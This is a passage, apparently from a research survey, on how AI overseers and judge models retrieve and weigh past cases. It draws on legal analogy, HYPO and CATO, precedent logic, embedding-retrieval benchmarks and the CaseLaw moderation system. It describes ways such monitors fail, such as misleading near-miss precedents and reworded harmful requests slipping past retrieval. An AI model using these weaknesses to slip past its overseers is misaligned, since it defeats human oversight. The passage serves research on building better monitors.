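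The objection to this method is that some of the verdicts are probably mistaken. For example, a zoologist might take over a project to sort animals into fish and mammals. The previous zoologist listed the flounder, mackerel, whale shark, whale and porpoise as fish, and the elephant, bat, kangaroo and pig as mammals. The new zoologist has to accept this list and classify a seal. The seal is like the porpoise in some ways and like the bat in others, and the correct definition of a fish doesn't help because it contradicts the list.

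When an overseer looks for the pattern behind a set of labels, the harm from wrong labels depends on which cases have them. Two of the zoologist's nine entries are wrong, and both are sea mammals, which would otherwise be the best guides to a seal. A few errors scattered across thousands of precedents would probably matter less. The Encyclopedia also describes a common reply to Alexander, that a principle drawn from imperfect cases can still carry some weight if it is close enough to the right one.

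Emily Sherwin, who has often written with Alexander, shares much of this skepticism but argues in *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law* (1999) that analogies have practical advantages, such as keeping legal change gradual, whether or not they have any rational force. In a 2006 essay, Sherwin adds that looking through past cases broadens a judge's perspective and makes it easier to assess what a proposed rule would do. A designer could likewise use a case library to test a draft policy before an overseer applies it.

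### Following a precedent and drawing an analogy

Researchers who study analogy often cite legal precedent as an example of it. Schauer (2008), in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, thinks they are confusing the two. Someone drawing an analogy picks a helpful case from many candidates to make the best decision now, whereas someone following legal precedent has to accept the earlier decision even if they disagree with it.

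By this standard, most overseers use their case libraries for analogy. AgentAuditor's judge model, for example, can read the retrieved cases and still reach a different verdict. The vote in Chen and Zhang's experiment was closer to legal precedent, because it settled the verdict whatever the participant thought of the result. An overseer bound this way needs a reliable test of when two cases are the same, because it can't use its own judgment to correct a bad match.

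### Finding the principle along the way

The best-known defender of legal analogy is Cass Sunstein, a professor at Harvard. Sunstein (2021), in *Analogical Reasoning*, breaks the process into five steps:

1. A past case has certain features.
2. The new case shares some or all of them.
3. The law treats the past case in a certain way.
4. A principle explains why. The judge may only create or discover this principle while thinking about the two cases.
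5. The new case falls under the same principle, so it should get the same treatment.

Sunstein calls the fourth step crucial and the most difficult. So he and Alexander agree that resemblance alone isn't enough, but they disagree about whether judges can legitimately get the missing principle from the cases themselves.

*MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 case that Alexander discusses, shows how this might work. The court had to decide whether a carmaker was liable for a defective wooden wheel to someone who had not bought the car from it directly. Earlier courts had held manufacturers liable to such people for a coffee urn, a scaffold and a bottle of poison labeled as medicine, but not for a carriage, a circular saw or an oil lamp. A search by topic would have returned the carriage case. The court instead found a principle about products that are reasonably certain to endanger people if made carelessly,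 and held the carmaker liable.

Sunstein also argues that people can agree on a modest principle without agreeing on the theory behind it, which he calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". Alexander illustrates this with disputes over lost property. One English court let the finder keep banknotes found on a shop floor, and another gave rings found at the bottom of a pool to the landowner. People with very different views about property might still agree that a brooch found in the window frame of a requisitioned house is more like the banknotes than the rings. Such agreements would be useful to a company whose staff can agree on how to decide particular posts but not on the wording of a policy.

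Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, take a position between the two sides. They think people often do see a similarity first, but that what they see depends on their knowledge and training. Lawyers, for example, already see cases in terms of legal categories. If so, a person's education fixes the relevant features in advance, without a written list. An overseer might acquire such categories in training, but its designer would have to test whether it had.

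### HYPO and CATO

Computer scientists have built programs that follow the stricter version of this view, in which the relevant features are written down. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2005), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, describe several that they helped create. The earliest, HYPO, came out of Kevin Ashley's doctoral research in the 1980s. It dealt with trade secrets disputes, in which one company (the plaintiff) accuses another (the defendant) of misusing its confidential information.

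HYPO describes cases by dimensions. A dimension is a way of approaching a dispute, together with knowledge of which changes in the facts would help each side. One dimension concerns how many times the plaintiff disclosed its own secret. The plaintiff's position weakens as the number of disclosures grows.

Given a new case, HYPO identifies which dimensions apply and retrieves past cases that share some of them. It arranges these in a "claim lattice", with the cases that share the most with the new one nearest the top, and chooses the best cases for each side. It then writes a three-part argument in which one side cites a precedent, the other distinguishes it by pointing to differences or cites a case that went the other way, and the first side responds. HYPO can also vary the facts, for instance by adding disclosures, to test where an argument becomes weak.

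Since HYPO argues for both sides, it doesn't have to pick a single most similar precedent. Rissland and colleagues note that similarity in law can depend on a person's viewpoint and the outcome they want. An overseer that retrieved the best case for "safe" and the best case for "unsafe" would give its judge model more useful material than one that retrieved the few most similar cases overall.

Vincent Aleven and Ashley later built CATO to teach law students to argue from cases. It uses factors, which are recurring patterns of fact that each favor one side, and arranges them in a hierarchy beneath the broader legal concerns they support. Suppose the defendant in a precedent signed a nondisclosure agreement and lost, while the new defendant signed nothing but knew that the information was confidential. The new defendant can emphasize the missing agreement, but the plaintiff can play it down,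 because signing an agreement and knowing that information is confidential both help to show that a defendant should have kept the secret. In a controlled experiment, CATO taught the basic skills of arguing from cases as well as an accomplished human instructor did.

### When a precedent binds

HYPO and CATO produce arguments but leave the decision to someone else. Models of precedential constraint aim to determine when a past verdict settles a new case. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, explain one that the philosopher John Horty proposed. A precedent binds if every difference makes the new case at least as strong for the side that won before. This requires two things:

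- The new case contains every factor that favored the winner in the precedent.
- The new case contains no factor favoring the loser that was absent from the precedent.

Suppose a designer has listed four factors for cases like the deleted folder. Two favor "unacceptable", namely that the agent did not check for a copy and that the data was the only copy. The other two, that the agent checked first and that the deletion served the user's task, favor "acceptable".

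| Case | Factors for "unacceptable" | Factors for "acceptable" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New case | no check, only copy | served the task | ? |
| Precedent S | none | checked, served the task | acceptable |
| Precedent R | no check | served the task | unacceptable |

R binds the new case. The factor behind R's verdict is present again, the new case adds another factor on the same side, and it has no factor favoring "acceptable" that R lacked. S doesn't bind, because the agent in the new case didn't check. The shared cache folder, which made S look close in the earlier comparisons, has no effect because the designer didn't list it.

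The test is strict, so it will often give no answer. If the user in the new case had said the files were disposable, the designer would presumably count this as a factor for "acceptable". R would then no longer bind, and the overseer would have to decide some other way.

Precedents can also bind in opposite directions. Di Florio and colleagues give this example from trade secrets law:

| Case | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant | Winner |
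|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | security measures | reverse-engineerable, disclosed to outsiders | plaintiff |
| 2 | security measures, deception by the defendant | reverse-engineerable | defendant |
| 3 | security measures, deception by the defendant | reverse-engineerable, disclosed to outsiders | ? |

Case 3 is at least as strong for the plaintiff as Case 1, which the plaintiff won, because it adds the deception. It is also at least as strong for the defendant as Case 2, which the defendant won, because it adds the disclosure. Both precedents bind, so the factors alone can't decide Case 3.

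The conflict arises because Cases 1 and 2 are already inconsistent. Case 2 is better for the plaintiff in both respects, yet the plaintiff won Case 1 and lost Case 2. A designer could have a program search a case library for such pairs and send them to a person for review. Embeddings offer no comparable check, since two cases with similar embeddings and opposite verdicts may both be right.

Di Florio and colleagues resolve conflicts as common-law courts do, by giving priority to the more recent decision of the higher court. Their logic also removes precedents that a court with the power to do so has since overruled. They haven't tested it on a real classifier, but a case library could easily record who decided each case and when, so that a ruling by a company's policy team outranked a contractor's label. This would make the overseer more predictable, although the higher-ranking decision could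 still be wrong.

### Can language models judge a distinction?

In *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, Sunstein (2001) argued that the computers of the time could not reason by analogy because they could not identify the principle that links or separates two cases. Language models can at least propose such principles, and a recent experiment tested a small part of the skill.

In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2025 on pairs of trade secrets cases, asking how a precedent differed from a new case. Each case was a list of four factors rather than a story. One program generated 253 problems for each task, and another worked out the correct answers from formal rules.

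The first task was to find every distinction, meaning every difference that makes the precedent a weaker guide to the new case. A distinction is either a factor that favored the winner in the precedent but is missing from the new case, or a factor in the new case that favors the other side and was missing from the precedent.

For the second task, the models also received CATO's hierarchy, with each link marked as strong or weak. They had to decide whether a given distinction could be emphasized and whether it could be downplayed. If the new case lacks a factor that helped the earlier winner, the winner's side can downplay the gap by finding another factor in the new case that supports the same broader concern. If there is no such factor, the other side can emphasize the gap. Weak support doesn't count if the same case contains a factor for the other side with a strong link to that concern.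 A factor can support several concerns, so some distinctions can be both emphasized and downplayed.

The third task was to find all the significant distinctions, which are those that someone can emphasize and nobody can downplay.

| Task | Five models that reason before answering | Qwen3 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Find all distinctions | 100% | 100% |
| Judge the role of one distinction | 64.8% to 92.1% | 30.0% |
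| Find all significant distinctions | 11.5% to 34.0% | 0% |

The scoring accounts for part of the drop, because a model got no credit on the third task unless its whole list was right. The reasoning version of Qwen3 judged 79% of distinctions correctly on the second task. At that rate, it would get all four distinctions in a problem right about 38% of the time, and its actual score was 34%. The same calculation gives about 72% for GPT-5, but no model scored above 34%, so GPT-5 must have had some further difficulty.

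The model gpt-oss-120b mistakenly found a significant distinction between a new case and a precedent in which the plaintiff had lost. The defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's in the new case but not in the precedent. The model missed that the earlier defendant had used invasive techniques to get the information, which helped the plaintiff on one of the same legal issues. The earlier plaintiff therefore had a similar advantage and still lost.

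Newer models may well do better, and an overseer may not need a language model for this step. Zhang and colleagues calculated the right answers with ordinary code, and a designer could do the same once each case had a list of factors. The language model would have the harder job of reading an untidy record and producing that list.

### Do models represent the factors?

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (October 2026), Zhang and Ashley looked for all 26 of CATO's factors inside three small language models. They used AI to write about 7,000 short passages that each expressed a factor, plus 901 that expressed none. For each factor, they trained a simple classifier to detect it from the models' internal activations.

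On new passages, the classifiers were almost perfect for every factor in all three models. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a passage with the factor above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The lowest score was 0.998. The researchers also broke the activations down into thousands of simpler features. Five well-chosen features gave an average score of about 0.99, while five random ones gave scores between 0.53 and 0.58.

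But a classifier that used only single words and pairs of adjacent words was nearly perfect too. Three of the four sample passages for "no security measures" mention a shared drive with no access controls, so a program could recognize them from the wording alone. The experiment shows that the information is available inside the models, but not whether they represent the legal idea or only its usual wording. Zhang and Ashley suggest testing passages in which the legal facts change but the wording does not, such as one where somebody other than the plaintiff took the security measures.

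They also found that one feature in the smallest model was the best single indicator both that someone could reverse-engineer the information and that the defendant actually did. A lawyer would want to keep these two factors separate. The overlap suggests a place to look for errors, though it doesn't prove that the model confuses the two, since the model has many other features.

### Keeping principles and cases

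A designer can fix some of the relevant features and leave the rest to past cases. Rissland and colleagues describe an early program of this kind, CABARET, which interpreted tax rules about home offices. If a taxpayer met all but one of a rule's conditions, CABARET could use past cases to argue that the last condition was also satisfied, or that it wasn't necessary.

Databricks' *MemAlign* applies a similar idea to judge models. An expert reviews some of the judge's verdicts and explains in ordinary language what is wrong with them. The system turns these explanations into general principles, such as judging safety by intent as well as language, and also stores individual cases, especially ones the judge got wrong. For each new case, the judge receives all the principles and the most relevant stored cases, which the system finds with an embedding search.

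The company removed each of the two parts in turn, and performance fell each time. This supports combining them, but the company ran the test itself, on a single criterion: whether a model correctly interprets an industry's technical terms. That is a different task from deciding whether an agent behaved recklessly. The test also doesn't show what happens when a principle and a retrieved case disagree, which matters because examples can override a rule that a model knows.

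The principles don't control the search either, so it could still miss a precedent like R. A stricter design would use the principles to choose which cases to retrieve.

### What a fixed list leaves out

Whoever writes the list has to choose how general each factor should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The relevant feature could be that the product was a drink, that it was something people consume, or that it could cause injury if made carelessly. All three fit the case, but they give different answers about a contaminated sandwich or a faulty ladder. A factor that can only be present or absent also leaves out differences of degree, so one disclosure to an outsider would count the same as a hundred, although HYPO's dimensions can distinguish them.

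A more serious problem is that nobody can list everything that will matter. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) applies to AI the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that people who make rules for the future don't know what facts will arise and aren't fully sure what they want. Suppose an agent confirms that a copy of a folder exists and then deletes the folder, knowing that another agent is about to erase the copy. This case matches S on all four factors above, so S binds and the overseer has to approve the deletion. An overseer with no list might at least have noticed the second agent.

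Courts can handle unforeseen cases because they can distinguish a precedent by a fact that the earlier ruling never mentioned. In one of the Encyclopedia's examples, a court rules that someone who received trust property as a gift must return it, because the trustee had no right to give it away. In a later case, the recipient has already used such a gift as security for a loan. The later court can leave the first decision intact and let this recipient keep the property by making a narrower ruling that adds the new fact to the earlier ones.

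An overseer's designer can do something similar by adding a factor, but someone then has to mark which old cases in the library contain it, and the old records may not contain enough information to tell. Alexander points out that a later court knows a past case only through the earlier court's opinion, which includes the details that seemed important at the time. This weakness is worse in a library that stores only lists of factors, which is another reason to keep the full records.

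## Do text embeddings find cases by surface or by structure?

Most of the overseers described so far begin with an embedding search, and the five views rest on different assumptions about what it returns. If the search works like the memory of people who read about Karla the hawk, it will tend to find precedent S (the other cache folder) and miss precedent R (the deleted contacts). Researchers have tested this in several ways, but rarely on the kind of material an overseer handles.

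### The same stories and an old model

*Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) used BERT, a language model from 2018, to compute embeddings for 18 story sets from Gentner and colleagues. Each set has a source story, a true analogy and a false one. In one source story, a principal takes a pay increase but refuses one to the teachers, and a teacher burns down the principal's office in revenge. In the true analogy, a captain takes a vacation but keeps the crew on board, and a sailor blows up the captain's cabin in revenge. In the false analogy, the sailor blows up the cabin out of impatience, before the captain announces anything.

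In BERT's embeddings, the true analogy had the higher cosine similarity to the source in 14 of the 18 sets (78%). Guessing would do at least this well less than 2% of the time, so the result is probably not luck. People who read the stories choose correctly 84.7% of the time. But the two similarity scores in each set were usually very close, and how difficult a set was for people was almost uncorrelated with how difficult it was for BERT (−0.03).

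This result is mildly good news for embeddings, but the test doesn't set surface against structure. Both candidates are about the same sailor and captain, and neither shares any characters with the source. In Gentner's terms, the test compares an analogy with a first-order match. The scores are so close that a third story about another angry teacher might have beaten both, but the sets used here contain no such story. The candidates' wording isn't quite equally close to the source either. Unlike the false analogy, the true analogy uses the word "revenge", as the source does, and tells its events in the same order. BERT is also a poor stand-in for current embedding models, which developers train specifically for search.

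### Stories that share a proverb

Analogical Reasoning over Narratives (ARN), a 2024 benchmark, includes misleading candidates. Its short stories illustrate proverbs, and two stories count as analogous if they illustrate the same one. Some analogous stories look alike and others don't. Similarly, some wrong candidates look like the story they are compared with and others don't. On this benchmark, the language models of the time did well when surface and structure agreed, but struggled with analogies between stories that looked different.

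In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) used ARN to compare models' internal representations with their answers. They ranked candidate stories by the cosine similarity of the activations inside small Llama 3 models. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find analogies in those activations, and asked models directly to score each candidate. The measure in the table, mean average precision, equals 1 when every analogous story ranks above every non-analogous one.

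| Method | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of Llama activations | 0.32 |
| Probe trained on Llama activations | 0.35 |
| Asking Llama | 0.35 |
| Asking GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 |

Some Llama models scored 0.35 when asked, and they ranked an analogous story above a non-analogous one slightly less than half the time, so 0.35 is probably about what guessing would give. Cosine similarity did no better. The two larger models could recognize most of the analogies, so the task was reasonable.

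An earlier study of somewhat larger models, *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025), was more encouraging. It used sets containing an analogous story and a distractor that shared many nouns with the source. In the middle layers of the models, a simple classifier became increasingly able to tell the two apart. Some models evidently represent the structure of a story, but structure that a trained classifier can detect may barely affect the distances that an embedding search relies on. Neither study tested embedding models built for search.

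### Where current retrievers stand

BRIGHT, also from 2024, tests search systems themselves. *QReason* (2026) describes it as 1,384 real-world queries that require more than matching words or general meaning. Many come from online forums. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) explains that others involve finding solved problems that use the same theorem as a new problem.

*Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists published results on a scale where 100 means the first ten results are in the best possible order. BM25, a standard word-matching method, averages 14.5. Three retrievers designed for queries that require reasoning average 24.4, 25.5 and 28.9. These scores are for searches with the original query, and systems that rewrite the query or rerank the results can score higher.

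The AoPS part of BRIGHT is the closest to a search for analogies, because the retriever is given a competition problem and has to find others solved by the same technique. BM25 scores 6.2 there, and the three retrievers score between 10.2 and 14.7. The retriever with the best overall average scores only 10.7, so doing well on BRIGHT as a whole does not guarantee finding structural matches.

Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026), in *OBLIQ-Bench*, see signs that BRIGHT, except for AoPS, is becoming too easy to distinguish between strong systems. Their own benchmark tests whether systems can find documents that show a pattern without mentioning it. One task is to search 507,729 conversations between people and AI systems for examples of a particular failure, such as breaking a formatting instruction several turns after receiving it and never correcting the mistake. An overseer looking for earlier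 cases of the same misbehavior needs a very similar kind of search.

Every search system did poorly on all five tasks, often scoring near zero. The researchers then added the missing documents to the candidate pool for three of the tasks, and GPT-5.2 picked them out far better than Gemini-Embedding-2, a recent embedding model. Related OpenAI models had labelled much of the data, which may have helped GPT-5.2. Even so, the documents contained a signal that a model could recognize by reading them but that the searches mostly missed.

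### Setting surface against structure

Mathematics allows a more direct test, because two problems can look different and be equivalent, or look nearly identical and have different answers. In *MathNet*, Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026) point out that x² + y² = 1 is equivalent to √(a² + b²) = 1 but not to x + y = 1, yet search models often rank x + y = 1 as the closer match. For each of thousands of competition problems, the team had a language model write equivalent versions that look different, and near-misses that keep the wording but change the mathematics.

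In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) used this material to test two embedding models that developers use in real products. They searched 117,088 items with 500 problems as queries.

| Embedding model | Disguise | Equivalent ranked first | Equivalent in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-embedding-001 | light | 12.2% | 97.6% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | heavy | 0.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | light | 8.6% | 95.2% |
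| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | heavy | 0.0% | 21.0% |

With heavy disguise, neither model ever ranked the right problem first. Depending on the model and the disguise, a planted near-miss accounted for 84% to 98% of the errors. One near-miss, which differed from the query only in a reversed inequality sign, had a cosine similarity of 0.860 to the query, while the real equivalent, with its variables renamed, scored 0.821. Precedent S is a near-miss of the same kind.

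A second step that compares structure, like the reranking in AgentAuditor, could have found the right match for many of the lightly disguised problems. But when the disguise was heavy, the right problem was missing from the top ten 45% of the time for the Gemini model and 79% of the time for the Qwen model.

These rates come from benchmark pairs designed to mislead, so they probably overstate the problem for ordinary cases. They may be more realistic for an overseer whose users deliberately reword harmful requests.

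Rashid and Kellis also searched 336 records of an agent doing six types of household task in a simulation, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. In the strictest version of the test, a result counted only if it showed the same type of task with a different object and a different container. Three embedding models ranked such a record first between 6.8% and 11.0% of the time, below the 14.1% expected by chance. They conclude that the models match literal words instead of the structure of the task.

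That conclusion seems too strong, because the strict scoring treats a record of the same task as a failure if it involves the same object. When any record of the right task type counted, the Qwen model's top result was correct 75.4% of the time. So about 72% of its apparent failures were records of the right task that shared the object or the container with the query, and those would usually make excellent precedents. The search often found the right procedure, but mostly when the record also shared an object or container with the query.

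Neither test varies surface and structure independently, which Gentner and colleagues did by crossing objects with causal structure. Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) come closer in *StructSim*. They had a language model write variants of 240 design ideas, separately keeping or changing the core mechanism (how the idea works) and the implementation (its devices and materials). Engineers judged which of two variants was more similar to the original. The table's results cover the triples (an original and two variants) for which most engineers agreed with the intended answer. The embedding model was OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, from 2024.

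| More similar variant | Less similar variant | Embedding model agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism only | Same implementation only | 25 of 31 |
| Same mechanism only | Neither | 34 of 36 |
| Same mechanism and implementation | Neither | 24 of 40 |
| Same mechanism and implementation | Same mechanism only | 1 of 35 |

The first row is doubtful evidence that the embedding model followed structure over surface. In the last row, ideas that shared both a mechanism and an implementation with the original came out as less similar to it than ideas that shared only the mechanism, and sharing more shouldn't have that effect. Perhaps the language model wrote the "same mechanism only" variants in words closest to the original, which would explain why they nearly always came out ahead, including in the first row.

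None of these studies tests a current embedding model on all four combinations of surface and structural similarity with the wording properly controlled. The Karla stories include all four combinations, but a model may have seen them in training, so a new set would be better.

### Describing cases before the search

If embeddings depend heavily on wording, a designer could change what the search embeds. *Teaching Through Analogies* (Barakat and Kochmar, 2026) tried this with analogies for science teaching. One analogy compares the respiratory system to an engine, matching oxygen with fuel, the lungs with the combustion chamber and the breathing muscles with the piston. The search has to find the engine when given the respiratory system.

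Given only the name of each system, seven embedding models put a right answer in the top 20 for an average of 55.7% of queries. Adding the system's parts ("sub-concepts") raised this to 67.3%. For OpenAI's larger embedding model, the rate rose from 71.0% to 79.2%. On a second collection, which includes a comparison between a volcanic eruption and an exploding boiler, the rate with names alone was 87.6%, leaving less room to improve.

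This supports writing structural descriptions into a case library, but the descriptions had an unfair advantage because the annotators chose parts to fit an analogy they already knew. Someone describing a precedent doesn't know the future cases it will be compared with. Embeddings alone succeeded 19.5% of the time. When a language model chose the best of the top ten candidates, it succeeded 24.5% of the time with human-written parts and 18.2% with parts that a language model generated.

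A 2026 research contest suggests that describing the plot may add little to a strong embedding model. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026), systems had to decide which of two stories was more like a third in theme, course of action and outcome. In the guidelines' example, a stranger finds a lost purse and returns it. A story about a stranger returning a lost ring is a better match than one about a man finding his own lost backpack.

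The best embedding entry extracted each story's course of action and gave only that to gemini-embedding-001. It scored 72.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The runner-up applied a mathematical correction to embeddings from the same model and scored 71.25%, a difference of three stories out of 400. The best system that could compare the stories directly scored 78.0%, which is about the accuracy the organizers estimate for a single human annotator. The organizers kept only examples on which two language models disagreed, so all these systems would probably do better on ordinary stories.

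### CaseLaw, a moderator that votes

The closest test on a working kind of overseer comes from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu (RedNote). In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe CaseLaw, a system that moderates posts by a vote among similar past cases. They tested it on posts that might stir up hostility between men and women. Much of this hostility is implicit, so a search for offensive words would miss it.

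CaseLaw first turns a post's text, images, video and speech into a structured description with five fields:

- six to eight suspicious passages, copied word for word
- the post's main claim, in about 150 to 200 words
- the topic
- the subtopic
- the type of expression, such as a complaint

An extraction model called NoteCap writes these fields, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B converts them into one embedding. The system then retrieves the 16 nearest precedents from a library of 40,000. Each precedent has its own similarity threshold and votes only if its similarity to the new post meets that threshold. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no precedent qualifies, the post goes to a human.

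The team sets the thresholds by testing how each precedent affects the number of violations caught and safe posts wrongly flagged. In the deleted folder example, S had a word-count similarity of 0.64 to the new case and R had 0.48. If S's threshold were 0.70 and R's were 0.45, only R would vote and the overseer would get the verdict right. A threshold can therefore exclude a precedent that often misleads the overseer, but the team needs enough labelled cases to identify it.

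To test the descriptions, the team changed only the text given to the embedding model. They used 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts. Precision is the share of posts the system labelled safe that were safe, and recall is the share of safe posts it labelled safe.

| Text given to the embedding model | Precision on safe posts | Recall on safe posts |
|---|---|---|
| Original post | 66.0% | 68.8% |
| Summary | 73.0% | 74.5% |
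| Structured description | 85.6% | 88.0% |

The share of unsafe posts among those passed as safe fell from about a third to about a seventh with the same embedding model. The ordering was the same on CoPro, a public collection of safe and unsafe prompts, where precision on safe prompts rose from 61.0% to 68.2% and then 85.4%.

However, the structured descriptions came from NoteCap, a model Xiaohongshu had trained on 100,000 annotated posts, while the summaries came from a language model without that training. The annotations did not contain final verdicts, but they taught NoteCap to select passages relevant to moderation risk. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the training and not from the structure.

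A separate experiment helps answer this objection. Lu and colleagues had three general-purpose models write the same structured fields for 5,000 posts. Precision on safe posts was 75.5% with Qwen-3.8-Max, 77.5% with Gemini-3.1-Pro and 80.0% with GPT-6.1-sol, compared with 85.3% for NoteCap. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 73.0% for summaries, because the reported results imply that only about a quarter of these posts were safe, and a smaller share of safe posts lowers precision even when error rates stay the same.

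Recall doesn't depend on that mix. On safe posts, the general-purpose models' recall was 2.8 to 6.1 points below NoteCap's, while recall with summaries was 13.5 points below. The general-purpose models may have been at a disadvantage, since the team set the thresholds on these same 5,000 posts and kept the same library for every extractor. So the structured format probably accounts for a good part of the gain, and the special training for some more. A cleaner test would have one model without the special training write both summaries and structured descriptions of the same posts.

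The general-purpose models were also less consistent than NoteCap. Over five attempts at describing each post, changes in wording altered the top five precedents for 11.6% of safe posts with GPT-6.1-sol and 22.6% with Qwen-3.8-Max, but never with NoteCap.

A search that uses better descriptions may still rely on surface similarity. Topics and copied passages are surface features, and CaseLaw may work partly by removing irrelevant surface details. The main claim is more likely to capture how the parts of a post are related, but the team didn't test each field separately.

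### When the policy changes

The policy-change test gives better evidence that CaseLaw can separate posts that look alike. The team added four exemptions, which changed the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in the full collection, while the posts stayed the same. One exemption covers factual discussion of a particular person that doesn't generalize to all men or all women. The others cover non-hostile emotions, constructive views, and legal or safety advice.

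CaseLaw adapted through new labels in its library, without retraining. The table gives averages over the four risk levels.

| System | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 66.0% | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |

If about a fifth of the test posts changed labels, a system that kept following the old policy would have lost far more than one or two points. CaseLaw must have classified most of the relabelled posts correctly, so their nearest precedents must usually have had the right new labels. The search therefore probably distinguished posts by something finer than general topic, such as whether a complaint was about one man or men in general.

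The test also gave CaseLaw a library that people had already relabelled. On a live platform, moderators would first have to find every affected precedent. The team suggests using embedding and keyword searches, which could miss precedents that fall under the new exemption but look different from the examples.

CaseLaw also needs a large and varied library. Its average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 64.0% with 1,000 precedents and 83.8% with 40,000. The score fell to 69.5% when three-quarters of the 40,000 had near-duplicates in the library. A varied library of 40,000 precedents on a single subject will often contain one that resembles the new post in both surface and structure. CaseLaw's success may depend on such precedents, and the experiments don't show how well it would do if the only sound precedent looked completely different from the post.

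## Does a judge set aside a misleading precedent once it has been retrieved?

A poor search does little harm if the judge model discards the bad precedents it receives. In the deleted folder example, a judge model that reads precedent S has to notice that one agent checked the folder and the other did not. It then has to keep S's verdict from affecting its own. This is a separate ability, because a judge could see that a precedent is a poor match and still lean towards its verdict.

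The students who read about Karla the hawk could recognize a poor match after retrieving it, since they gave low soundness ratings to surface matches that had come readily to mind. But they had no decisions to make, so the study did not test how far a poor match would have swayed them.

### When people know better

In 1988, the psychologist Laura Novick compared experts and novices on mathematics problems. Some earlier problems were distractors, which looked like the new problem but needed a different method. Both groups thought of the distractors, and Gentner and colleagues cite the study as evidence that superficial features often bring earlier problems to mind. But the experts rejected the distractors sooner. Like the physics experts who sorted problems by principle, they probably saw each problem's structure and so noticed quickly that an old method didn't fit.

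A misleading precedent is probably easier to reject in mathematics than usual, because a wrong method often gets stuck or gives an obviously wrong answer. Many other kinds of judgment come with no such warning. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented college players. Players got higher ratings when their descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. In another of the paper's studies, 42 political science students recommended how to resolve an invented international crisis, and irrelevant similarities to past crises influenced their recommendations.

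These groups were small, but the comparisons swayed the coaches and sportswriters even though they knew the subject well. An overseer's verdicts are more like player ratings than answers to algebra problems, because a wrong "acceptable" looks much like a right one.

Knowing a clear rule doesn't always keep people from following a misleading precedent either. Allen and Brooks (1991) taught people an explicit rule for sorting drawings of imaginary animals into two kinds, let them practice, and then showed them new animals. Some of the new animals closely resembled a practice animal of the other kind. People made more mistakes on these, even though the rule still gave the right answer and they had everything they needed to apply it.

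Brooks later helped test the same idea in medicine. In *Influence of a Single Example on Subsequent Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999) divided 41 medical students and 27 family medicine residents between two teaching sessions on electrocardiograms, traces of the heart's electrical activity. Each trace came with some clinical information about the patient. A single earlier example changed how the trainees read later traces. Like an overseer with written rules and a few precedents, the trainees had both general knowledge of what to look for and a memorable case.

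### GPT-4 and the dolphins

*Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) compared how people and GPT-4 choose between a useful story and a misleading one. The study tested 199 business school students and ran the version of GPT-4 available in September 2024 60 times.

Everyone read two stories. One was the radiation problem with its solution. In the other, rescued sailors say that dolphins saved them by nudging them towards land. Dolphins actually nudge people in every direction, and only the sailors who reached an island survived to describe it.

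Each story fits one of two business problems. In the first, a factory needs more supplies than the roads or the railway alone can carry, so it should divide them among several routes. In the second, a company runs a voluntary training course, and productivity rises by 23% among the people who finish it. The company then makes the course compulsory, and productivity falls by 8%. The first result was misleading because people who disliked the course could drop out.

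Each participant worked on one problem, first without help and then after a hint that one of the stories could be useful. The researchers also asked which story they had used. These are the results after the hint:

| | Named the right story | Named the wrong story |
|---|---|---|
| People | 30 of 92 | 12 of 92 |
| GPT-4 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

GPT-4 named both stories in all but one run, although the hint had mentioned only one story. Puranam and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 rarely misses an analogy but accepts far too many, while people are selective and miss most of the good ones. But 12 of the 42 stories people named were wrong, so they were only fairly selective.

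GPT-4 and people also tended to make different mistakes. GPT-4 mostly erred by relying on surface resemblance. For example, the dolphins led it to suggest underwater drones that could carry goods for the coastal factory. People more often misapplied a story's causes. One person compared the training course to a strong beam that cures the tumor but damages the tissue around it.

GPT-4 solved the problems even though it chose stories poorly. After the hint, all 30 of its answers included the right solution, compared with 21 of the 92 answers from people. But the task was to suggest as many solutions as possible, so a bad idea from one story could appear next to a good idea from the other. An overseer has to return a single verdict, so a judge model that draws on both S and R has to decide between them.

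Before the hint, GPT-4 responded that it had used neither story. Putting precedents in a judge model's prompt effectively gives the same hint, because their presence implies that they are relevant. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may be more selective. A designer could also state in the prompt that some of the precedents may not apply.

### Agents that follow their own records

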